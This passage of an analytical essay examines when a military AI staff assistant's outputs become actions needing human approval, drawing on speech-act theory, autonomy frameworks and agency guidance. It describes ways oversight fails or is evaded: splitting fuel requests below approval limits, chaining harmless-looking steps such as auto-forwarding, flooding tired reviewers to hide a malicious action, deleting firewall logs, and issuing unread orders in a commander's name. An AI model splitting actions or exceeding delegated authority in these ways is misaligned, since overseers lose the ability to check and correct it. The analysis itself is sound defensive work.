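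*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) defends the boldest position in the second camp. Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that people ask ChatGPT questions and it answers them. They argue that answering is a speech act, speech acts are actions, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full agent that can make assertions, offer suggestions and give commands. A sceptic will reply that the first observation already assumes the argument's conclusion. Cappelen and Dever answer that people accept the same evidence about one another every day without examining anyone's brain.

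A more modest version of the second camp's view considers only function, so a message counts as a request if it serves as one in an exchange, whatever lies behind it. The older agent languages work this way, and *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* uses Searle's five classes to sort messages between language models in a bluffing game. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that the two sides often misunderstand each other because they conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency. There are also intermediate positions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong considerations both for and against chatbot assertion, and Tiehen credits them with the idea of a "proto-assertion", which resembles assertion but requires less of the speaker.

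Looking inside the models is unlikely to settle this soon. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes attempts to read beliefs from a model's internal activity. Detectors trained to recognise when a model represented a statement as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. A runtime that had to confirm an intention before classing an output would have no reliable way to do so.

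A headquarters can decide how to treat orders from an AI assistant without settling whether the assistant can mean what it says. If Cappelen and Dever are right, the assistant can say "move to the river" and mean it, but it has no more authority than the person who tries to give orders on Austin's island. If Tiehen is right, it cannot mean anything it says. Either way, it cannot bind a battalion. The dispute matters more for advice, since a planner might want to know whether there is an adviser to trust or only a text to check. Even if there is an adviser, the planner should check what it says about the bridge.

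### Speaking for someone else

The third camp treats the software as a proxy through which some person or institution speaks. People already accept this in commerce. When a customer orders chocolate through a voice assistant, the contract is with the shop. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, in a passage Löhr quotes, say such systems produce speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them.

Löhr objects that this fails for systems that keep learning after they are sold. If an assistant promises to turn on the oven at six and the food is cold when the owner gets home, complaining to the manufacturer seems pointless, because the product works as described and nobody at the company made or knew of the promise. A promise has been broken, but nobody can be held to it. Löhr concludes that people must either extend the idea of responsibility to the assistant itself or admit that they have no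 words for what it does.

Courts may be less troubled by the gap. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from Jake Moffatt after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay, although nobody at the airline had written or approved that answer to Moffatt. The law can evidently hold an institution responsible for particular statements it did not foresee.

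In a brigade, the hard part is identifying whom the assistant speaks for. It can hardly speak for its engineers, because a contractor has no power to send a battalion anywhere. The planner who typed the request has no such power either. That leaves the commander, for whom the assistant can speak only if the commander has authorised it to.

Sometimes a commander issues the order even though software transmits it. Suppose the commander signs an order that sends 2nd Battalion south if the northern bridge falls, and software transmits it when a sensor reports the collapse. The commander has chosen both the wording and the condition, although no officer handles the message when it is sent. A standing permission to issue any order that changes a start time by less than an hour delegates more, because the commander has approved a kind of order without seeing the particular one. If the permission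 covered whatever order seemed necessary, the order would still carry the commander's name but would reflect very little of the commander's judgement.

Some writers would restrict the speech acts an AI may perform. *The limits of artificial intelligence in legal speech* (2026) accepts AI help with legal work but reserves every binding legal act for authorised people. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) reports an earlier proposal by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that expressing feelings, making commitments and issuing declarations are unsuitable for language systems. That list omits directives, so an AI that gave orders would not obviously break the rule. But an order resembles a declaration, because a valid one changes the recipients' duties as soon as they receive it.

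### An order that nobody gave

The order was issued in the commander's name, but no officer has read it. Unless the commander has delegated to the assistant the power to issue it, the order lacks authority, and on most accounts it has no intention behind it either. In Austin's terms it is a misfire, which means that the order is void.

Applied strictly, the speech-act criterion gives an absurd result. If only a genuine order counts as an action, the clearest action among the eight outputs doesn't count, because it was defective as an order. The less authority an assistant had, the fewer of its outputs would need approval.

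The battalions will move anyway. Under the Manual, soldiers may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and they disobey at their own risk unless it is patently illegal. A company commander who reads the order at 0300 can't tell that nobody at brigade has read it. If the company stayed put, a prosecutor would probably have no case, because no superior officer gave a command. But the commander would learn this only afterwards, so almost anyone in that position would obey.

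People can carry out an order even when the person giving it has no authority, and impostors have exploited this. On 16 October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker with a long criminal record, put on a second-hand captain's uniform and stopped some soldiers in Berlin. About ten of them followed him by train to the town of Köpenick, where they occupied the town hall and arrested the mayor on his orders, although all of his orders were void. Voigt left with the town's cash.

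A better version of the criterion classes an output by how a reasonable recipient would take it. If the words, the channel and the name at the bottom would make a competent battalion officer feel bound, the output counts as an order when the headquarters decides what needs approval. Whether the order was valid is a separate question for lawyers. Similarly, a forged cheque gives a bank no right to the customer's money, but the bank's controls still have to cover forged cheques.

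Sbisà's account of speech acts helps explain how a void order can hold for a time. On her view, the duties and rights that a speech act creates exist because the people involved agree in treating them as real, and they lapse if someone shows that the act was defective. Until somebody calls the brigade to ask, everyone treats the battalions as under orders, and the battalions act accordingly.

This version doesn't let impostors give orders, because an impostor still acquires no right to obedience. Actual uptake comes too late for the runtime to use, so the test is how a reasonable recipient would take the message. That depends partly on training. If every battalion knows that unsigned text from the assistant is only information, the same message becomes much less like an order.

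The law of agency, which governs when one person can bind another, has a similar idea called apparent authority. A deal may bind a company even if its representative had no permission to make it, provided the company's own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe he did. Voigt bought his uniform, so the army had done little to create the appearance of authority. A brigade that gives its assistant access to the command network and the commander's signature block creates that appearance itself, which is a good reason to hold whoever granted the access responsible, even if that person never expected the assistant to use it.

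When the headquarters discovers the order, there is strictly nothing to withdraw, because nobody gave an order. The headquarters must still send a message telling the battalions to stop, or the commander must read the order and adopt it, and either way an officer performs the speech act that was missing.

False orders also make people doubt real ones. In October 1943, German speakers in England began broadcasting instructions to German night-fighter pilots on their controllers' frequencies, which gave the pilots reason to doubt genuine instructions too. If an assistant publishes one order that no officer has read, battalions may start calling back to check later orders when they should be moving.

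### Requests that no person hears

The table shows which speech act each test output would be if an officer had produced it, and whether it would bind anyone.

| Output | Speech act | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Statement, and perhaps advice | No |
| Private draft | None yet | No |
| Shared draft | None, though readers may take it for an order | Only by mistake |
| Partner query | Question | No, unless an agreement obliges the ally to answer |
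| Sensor request | Request, addressed to software | No person |
| Approved list | Recommendation | Only if officers are under orders to follow it |
| Sent message | Request | No, but the unit owes a reply |
| Issued order | Order, though void | The battalions will think so |

The message sent to the neighbouring unit is a request. Löhr notes that a request normally obliges the hearer either to comply or to justify refusing, while a legitimate order needs no justification from the person who gives it. The message is not an order, because the unit may refuse, and it is not advice, because it serves the brigade rather than the unit that receives it. It also commits the brigade, since a neighbour who agrees to hold the road will expect a convoy to use it and may keep a company there that it needs elsewhere. That commitment is enough to require an officer's approval, even though the message does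 not clearly fit the criterion's contrast between duties and reasons.

The criterion does not cover some outputs. The sensor request has the form of a request, and an older agent language would label it as one, but it goes to a queue, a program that does not recognise intentions and has no obligation to reply. A drone changes course without anyone telling a person to do anything. *Transforming Agency* (2024) describes how, because so much runs on digital text, software can directly carry out a command given in ordinary words. No hearer has to understand the order and decide to obey it. Hart's and Raz's theories concern how an order affects the hearer's reasons, so they do not apply to a queue, which has no reasons.

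The same gap appears when an assistant deletes the only copy of a planner's notes, because the deletion doesn't communicate anything to anyone. The partner query is a real question, but it is risky because the ally logs it, and the ally could learn just as much from that log if the database had returned an error.

It would be a serious mistake to class these outputs as harmless because they order nobody, and they will become more common as more of a headquarters' queues and schedules run without people. A person may also be involved later in the process. If the sensor queue assigns the flight to a human pilot, the pilot receives a tasking that looks like any other order, although no officer decided to give it. The brigade would then have to treat the sensor request like the issued order. To know this in advance, it would have to find out what the queue does with the requests it accepts.

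## Tests that combine several criteria

Each criterion so far misses at least one case. The speech-act criterion misses the sensor request, because the request goes to a queue and not to someone who can take orders. The boundary criterion misses the approved list, because a strike from the list still has to go through an officer. Combining criteria might close these gaps, but someone has to choose how to combine them.

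### Rashid's four questions

Rashid (2026), in *From Recommender to Actor*, proposes four criteria for the point at which a model's output stops being information and becomes an intervention in the world. A plainer account by the same author, *When the Machine Starts to Act*, puts them as questions:

- Causal efficacy. Can the system change something outside itself?
- Autonomy. Does it choose the means, or only follow a precise instruction?
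- Irreversibility. Would the consequences be hard to undo?
- Moral salience. Is something important at stake, such as a person's rights or the public's trust in an institution?

Rashid describes a system that gets a yes to these questions as having "delegated executable authority". This most naturally means that all four answers must be yes, since the questions are yes-or-no and the plainer account gives no way to trade one answer against another. Rashid also calls this a "threshold account", which could instead mean a total score, where a very serious effect could count as enough even if it were easy to reverse.

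If an output must meet all four criteria to count as an action, the test excludes most of the experiences that led Rashid to write the paper. Rashid gave a coding agent full use of a virtual machine, where it built a spreadsheet and an interactive website. Another agent later adjusted system settings to fix slow drivers. Rashid describes a shift from "here is what you could do" to "I have done it". But anyone can delete a spreadsheet, a setting can usually be changed back, and neither matters much to other people. The four criteria work better for deciding which actions deserve serious oversight than for deciding what counts as an action.

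Autonomy is the hardest of the four criteria to defend as a requirement. Suppose the planner dictates a message word for word and tells the assistant to send it to the neighbouring unit. The assistant chooses nothing, but the unit still receives a message. Rashid could reply that the planner acted and the assistant only carried the words, as a telephone does. The message would also count as the planner's action under the boundary criterion, since the planner settled on that exact text.

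The reply fails when an instruction is precise but uninformed. If the planner says "at 0600, send the file in this folder to all four battalions" without having opened the file, the assistant again makes no choices. The battalions still receive an order that no officer has read, and a ten-line script without AI could cause the same harm.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. An assistant that follows a fixed checklist but has access to the command network has little autonomy and a large action-space. An assistant that plans freely but has no tools has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space,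 since it can't send anything to anyone.

Autonomy still affects how much can go wrong. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), agents with more autonomy make more of the intermediate decisions themselves, so users have fewer chances to step in before an effect occurs, and agents have more chances to go beyond what the user asked for. That is a good reason to watch an autonomous assistant more closely, but the messages an obedient assistant sends have equally real effects.

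### Five properties and five levels

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, asks how much freedom software should have over a given action. The scheme is for software security, where AI models now write code, defend it and attack it in tests. It uses five properties:

- Consequence is how much harm a wrong action would do.
- Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone could undo it.
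- Time-criticality is high when the decision cannot wait for a competent person to review it.
- Verifiability is high when something independent of the model can check the result.
- Adversarial exposure is high when an opponent can shape the information behind the action, or when the action changes the model or its safeguards.

These properties set the highest permissible level of autonomy. At the lowest, L0, a person does the work and software at most supplies information.

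| Level | Who does what | When Ghanem allows it |
|---|---|---|
| L1, advisory | Software proposes, and a person decides and acts | The result is hard to verify, and the action is serious or exposed to an adversary |
| L2, approved | Software acts after a person approves the particular action | The action is serious or hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review |
| L3, bounded | Software acts within limits that a person set beforehand, and a person can halt it | The action is urgent and easy to undo or verify, or it meets all but one of the L4 conditions |
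| L4, full | Software acts, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all | The action is easy to undo, minor, easy to verify and not exposed to an adversary |

Some decisions stay with people at every level, including any change to the limits themselves.

A ranked list of targets would go no higher than L1. Mistakes could kill people, nobody has an independent way to confirm the whole ranking, and an enemy can influence it with decoys. None of the five criteria in the earlier sections covers decoys. A sensor request could reach L3 if it expired automatically, like Ghanem's example of a network block that lifts after a set time. The issued order fits two rows. It fits L2 because it is serious and leaves time for review, but it also fits L1 because no independent tool can confirm that the plan is sound. Ghanem doesn't state which row takes priority. The cautious choice is L1, where an officer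 issues the order personally.

Ghanem's account of verifiability is useful for any headquarters that wants a second AI model to check the first. Two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. Ghanem measures this with the ratio

ρ = P(escape) / (P(error) × P(miss))

where P(error) is the share of the first model's outputs that contain an error, P(miss) is the share of independently planted errors that the checker misses, and P(escape) is the share of all outputs that contain an error and still pass. If the two fail independently, ρ is 1. Suppose 3 per cent of 200 daily drafts contain a serious error and the checker misses 10 per cent of planted errors. Independence predicts 0.6 bad drafts a day getting through. If an audit finds 1.8, then ρ is 3, and the checker is missing 30 per cent of the first model's own errors, three times its rate on planted ones.

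Ghanem's scheme allows full autonomy for software that ranks security alerts, because ranking changes nothing in the network. But this leaves a gap, since an analyst who reads only the top fifty alerts will never see an alert ranked 900th. Ghanem asks for audits of how the ranking drifts, which would help if the auditors also read alerts from the bottom of the list.

Ghanem presents no new experiments and leaves the thresholds for "high" and "low" to whoever is accountable for the system, so two brigades could apply the same table and reach opposite answers. Ghanem also cautions that physical systems, where actions often can't be undone, would need separate treatment, a caution that applies to drones and convoys.

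Military doctrine has barely begun to draw these distinctions. *Agentic Warfare*, a short paper by Scale AI, which sells AI to the US military, urges the Pentagon to define three kinds of machine authority ("advise, recommend, orchestrate") and to grade them by function, level of command and consequence. Planning and logistics could use more machine support sooner, while lethal or escalatory functions would need more human judgment. The paper leaves the definitions to the Joint Staff.

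### What six cyber agencies want people to approve

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published joint guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It distinguishes generative AI, which creates content "intended for human use or action", from agentic AI, which can plan and act without human intervention. This distinction classifies whole systems, so it is little help with a staff assistant that both writes comparisons and sends messages.

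Their advice on approvals is more useful. They want a person to review or approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network (egress) or deleting critical records. These examples draw on different criteria. Egress crosses a boundary, deletion may be permanent, and a reset interrupts everyone who uses the system. The partner query would count as egress if the ally's database is on another network, so a person would have to approve a request that web engineers call safe.

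The agencies insist that system designers or operators decide when approval is necessary and not delegate that decision to the AI. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives an update agent broad access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and evidence of an intrusion could be lost with the logs. If the agent had been responsible for deciding when to ask for approval, it would probably have treated the log cleanup as routine. The agencies therefore recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

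The six agencies also advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but a brigade in combat has few of those. One of the agencies, the US National Security Agency, is part of the Department of Defense, whose staff already build agents in large numbers.

### The eight outputs against five criteria

The table below applies the criteria from the earlier sections to all eight outputs. The boundary runs around the planner's workspace, lasting effects count if they would occur with nobody stepping in, and speech acts are classified by how a reasonable recipient would take them. "Advice" means only that the criterion does not class the output as an action. Where an answer is open to fair dispute, a short reason follows it.

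| Output | Boundary | Reversibility | Independent check | Third parties | Speech act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Advice | Advice, ignoring what the planner learns | Advice, if the planner weighs it | Advice | Advice |
| Private draft | Advice | Advice | Advice, unless someone sends it unread | Advice | Advice |
| Shared draft | Action | Action: readers can't unlearn it | Advice: nobody has told readers to act | Action: it reveals each battalion's plans to the others | Advice: the folder is not a channel for orders |
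| Partner query | Action: the ally can read the log | Action: the brigade can't erase the log | Action | Action: the log hints at where battalions will cross | Advice: it is a question |
| Sensor request | Action | Action: the drone flies unless someone cancels | Action | Action: another unit may lose coverage | Advice: no person hears it |
| Approved list | Advice: an officer decides | Advice: staff can withdraw the list, though not a strike | Action | Action: a hurried approval is hardly an informed choice | Advice, unless officers must follow it |
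| Sent message | Action | Action | Action: the unit can refuse, but nobody checked the message | Action: the unit may think an officer wrote it | Advice: it is a request, though it commits the brigade |
| Issued order | Action | Action | Action | Action | Action: it is void, but the battalions will obey |

Six outputs count as actions under the third-party criterion, one under the speech-act criterion, and five under each of the other three. The boundary and reversibility columns match on every output, but this means less than it seems to, because the reversibility criterion needs a boundary to settle whose reading counts. The two criteria would still give different results for the planner's deleted notes.

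### Any, all or in stages

Suppose first that an output counts as an action if it meets any one criterion. This rule classes six outputs as actions and only the comparison and the private draft as advice, which is defensible. Its worst mistake is to ignore whether someone has properly checked an output. If the commander reads, corrects and signs the order before the assistant sends it, the rule still classes it as an action, because it binds the battalions and can't be recalled. The rule also gives a routine question about a bridge the same label as an order to four battalions, and an officer who has to treat the two alike will soon stop reading both.

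If an output must meet all five criteria to count as an action, only the issued order qualifies. The worst mistake is that the approved target list counts as advice, although it is the output most likely to kill someone. Rashid's test, read strictly, makes the same mistake, because the software that ranks the targets changes nothing by itself. The five-criteria rule is also easy to evade. If the assistant wrote "2nd Battalion may wish to move at 0600", a reasonable recipient might read the order as a suggestion, which would leave the brigade with no actions to approve.

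Requiring an output to meet at least three of the five criteria does not solve the problem. This rule classifies five outputs as actions, but still not the approved list, which meets only two criteria. The criteria are not equally reliable for every output, so simply counting them gives too much weight to the wrong ones.

A staged rule uses the criteria for different jobs.

1. Does an effect follow without a further independent decision? Changes that only the planner can see, and that the planner can undo, do not count. If no effect follows, the output is advice.
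2. If one does, can the people responsible undo it, and does it fall on anyone who did not agree to it? The answers set the level of care.

The first step identifies the same six actions as the "any" rule, but an order that the commander has properly read and signed no longer needs another approval. The second step separates the six and treats the sensor request differently depending on whether another unit has already booked the drone.

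| Output | Can the brigade undo it? | Who else does it affect? | Care it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor request, free slot | Yes, until the drone flies | People under observation | Automatic within set limits, with notice to the planner |
| Shared draft | Only until someone opens it | Four battalions | A short delay before readers can see it |
| Partner query | No | The brigade's own battalions | Approval, or a standing list of permitted questions |
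| Sensor request, slot taken | Partly | The unit that loses coverage | Approval from an officer over both units |
| Sent message | No | The neighbouring unit | An officer reads it first |
| Issued order | No | Four battalions | The commander or an authorised officer reads and signs it |
| Approved list | Not after a strike | People near the targets | Evidence and time for every target, and tests of how many errors officers catch |

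The staged rule fails worst when the assistant's comparison leaves out the best route. The planner studies the comparison with a map, makes an independent decision and chooses the better of two bad routes. Because the comparison took effect only through that decision, the rule requires no care. A headquarters would have to cover this case separately, perhaps by having officers sketch their own options before they see the assistant's. Ghanem recommends a similar order for approvals, with reviewers recording their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation.

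The second step also omits the severity of the possible harm. Ghanem's scheme and the agencies' guidance both include it as a separate factor, and a brigade that used the staged rule would need to assess it separately too.

### Harmless steps that add up

Any rule that examines one output at a time can miss the combined effect of several. Suppose the assistant sets up automatic forwarding from the planner's private folder to the battalions. The folder is empty, so nothing is sent yet. An hour later the assistant saves a draft order there, as it has done many times before, and all four battalions receive it. The staged rule classes the second step as an action because the order reached the battalions without anyone deciding to send it. But a runtime that classifies saves by folder name will still treat it as a private save.

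*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) argues that individually plausible actions can combine into unsafe outcomes, so assessing each step separately is not enough. The six agencies add that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, which can turn a small error into a large one.

The runtime therefore has to keep a record of the session and judge each call against it. The session guard that Waghmare and Sufi tested did this for data leaks. In the forwarding example, the runtime would have to treat any change to permissions or forwarding as an action in its own right, because it changes the class of everything the assistant saves afterwards.

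Splitting divides one large action into pieces that each stay under a limit. IMDA describes arrangements in which an agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Suppose a brigade requires approval for fuel requests above 10,000 litres. Five requests for 9,000 litres each would move 45,000 litres without approval. A standing permission to change start times by less than an hour has the same weakness, since three 50-minute delays would postpone an attack by two and a half hours.

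Nobody has to intend this. An assistant whose request for 45,000 litres fails may simply try smaller amounts until one goes through. The remedy is to limit the total:

q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≤ Q

Here the q's are all the amounts requested for one purpose within a period, and Q is the most the brigade allows without approval. The period has to roll forward continuously, because a limit that resets at midnight permits one request at 2355 and another at 0005. The sum must also include requests from any other agents the assistant started. For start times, the runtime should compare each new time with the one the commander originally approved, not with the latest change.

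Totals can't catch every case where an action is split into smaller parts. For example, the assistant could spread its questions to the ally about the bridge and the river over several days. The questions have no common unit to add up, so someone would have to notice that together they describe a crossing.

### When approvals wear people out

Catching chains and splits means sending more requests to people, which can make those people worse at judging them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who is perfect for the first C requests and then declines. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request number ℓ is

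r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each request after the first C, until it reaches 20 per cent. Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be difficult. With C at 25, the safest policy sent 64 per cent of the actions to a person and let through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 57 per cent when every action went to a person. These rates are high because the automatic guard that sorted the actions was weak.

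The same formula applies to a brigade with 200 drafts a day, six of them bad and spread evenly through the day. With C at 25, a reviewer who sees all 200 catches about 38 per cent of the bad drafts, or about 2.3 a day. A reviewer who sees only the 50 riskiest catches about 87 per cent of the bad drafts among them. Reviewing only those 50 is therefore safer if the sorting puts at least three of the six bad drafts in that group.

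Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and did not fit the curve to real people. A large study of programmers supports the assumption, though. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on detailed comments fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' changes stayed about the same size, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty, and some reviewers may have learned correctly which kinds of change were safe.

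An enemy can also exploit tired reviewers. Turan simulated an attacker hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. When it sent 26 per cent, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. An enemy who could feed false reports to a staff assistant might provoke a flood of requests just before an important one.

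The wording of approval requests matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files. Approving a command to run a setup script, for instance, permits whatever code the script contains. An officer should likewise see "send this text to four battalions", along with the text, rather than a tool name and a folder number. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often review succeeds.

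Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, auditing a sample of actions taken within firm limits would catch more errors than having a person approve every action, and leaves this hypothesis for others to test. An audit comes too late to stop a mistaken order or strike. It would suit requests for free sensor slots, where a person could examine twenty a week carefully and tighten the limits if several were wrong.

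*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists signs that reviewers have stopped reviewing. Their approval rate holds steady while they spend less time on reviews, or they no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. The paper also suggests rotating people between tasks and removing targets that reward volume. If a commander praises an empty queue, the watch officer has a reason to approve items without reviewing them.

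### Who should classify the outputs

A designer who classifies outputs before the assistant goes into use can check details that nobody will have time to investigate later, such as whether the sensor queue sends its requests to a human pilot. But the designer can't know which folder the assistant will choose on a given night, or whether another unit will have booked the drone. General labels on tools don't supply this information. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a census of 98,291 registered tools by Trofimov and Novikov, which found that suppliers often attach hints but that the hints are too coarse to show what a call does.

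Designers may not agree with one another either. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer rated 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. Agreement among the three was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Human officers might agree more or less, but a brigade can't assume that two of them will classify actions the same way, so one named person should decide.

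The runtime can check the exact text, the destination and the earlier calls in the session, which the designer cannot know in advance. It has to check them at every call because, as the six agencies warn, an attacker can exploit a permission that the system checked only at startup. Runtime checks are much less reliable for assessing the people who approve calls, since they record only clicks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent's real level of autonomy is higher than the level in the policy. It suggests testing reviewers with planted errors and measuring how long they take and how often they edit or reject proposals. If the results were poor, the person responsible would have to reclassify the whole workflow as action.

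The assistant has one advantage over both, because it often writes down the purpose of a call. *The Concept* describes a coding agent that has to attach a type and a reason to every command. The type "collect-info" covers read-only observation, and "change-state" covers changes meant to last. The labels make a log much easier to read. But an assistant could label the partner query "collect-info" in good faith, and the ally would still learn where the brigade plans to cross.

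Training an assistant to ask before it acts is not reliable enough by itself. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that a model trained to ask for confirmation, without seeing the tools' hints, learned to associate asking with particular tool names and asked much less often with unfamiliar tools. If a brigade replaced its messaging software, the assistant might stop asking before it sent messages.

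*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that the model only propose plans, drafts and tool calls, while something outside the model authorises them. The assistant's own classification is still useful, as long as it can only make the runtime more cautious. If the assistant marks a routine query as risky, the runtime can hold it for an officer, which delays it by a minute. The runtime should also hold an order to four battalions, even if the assistant marks it as harmless.
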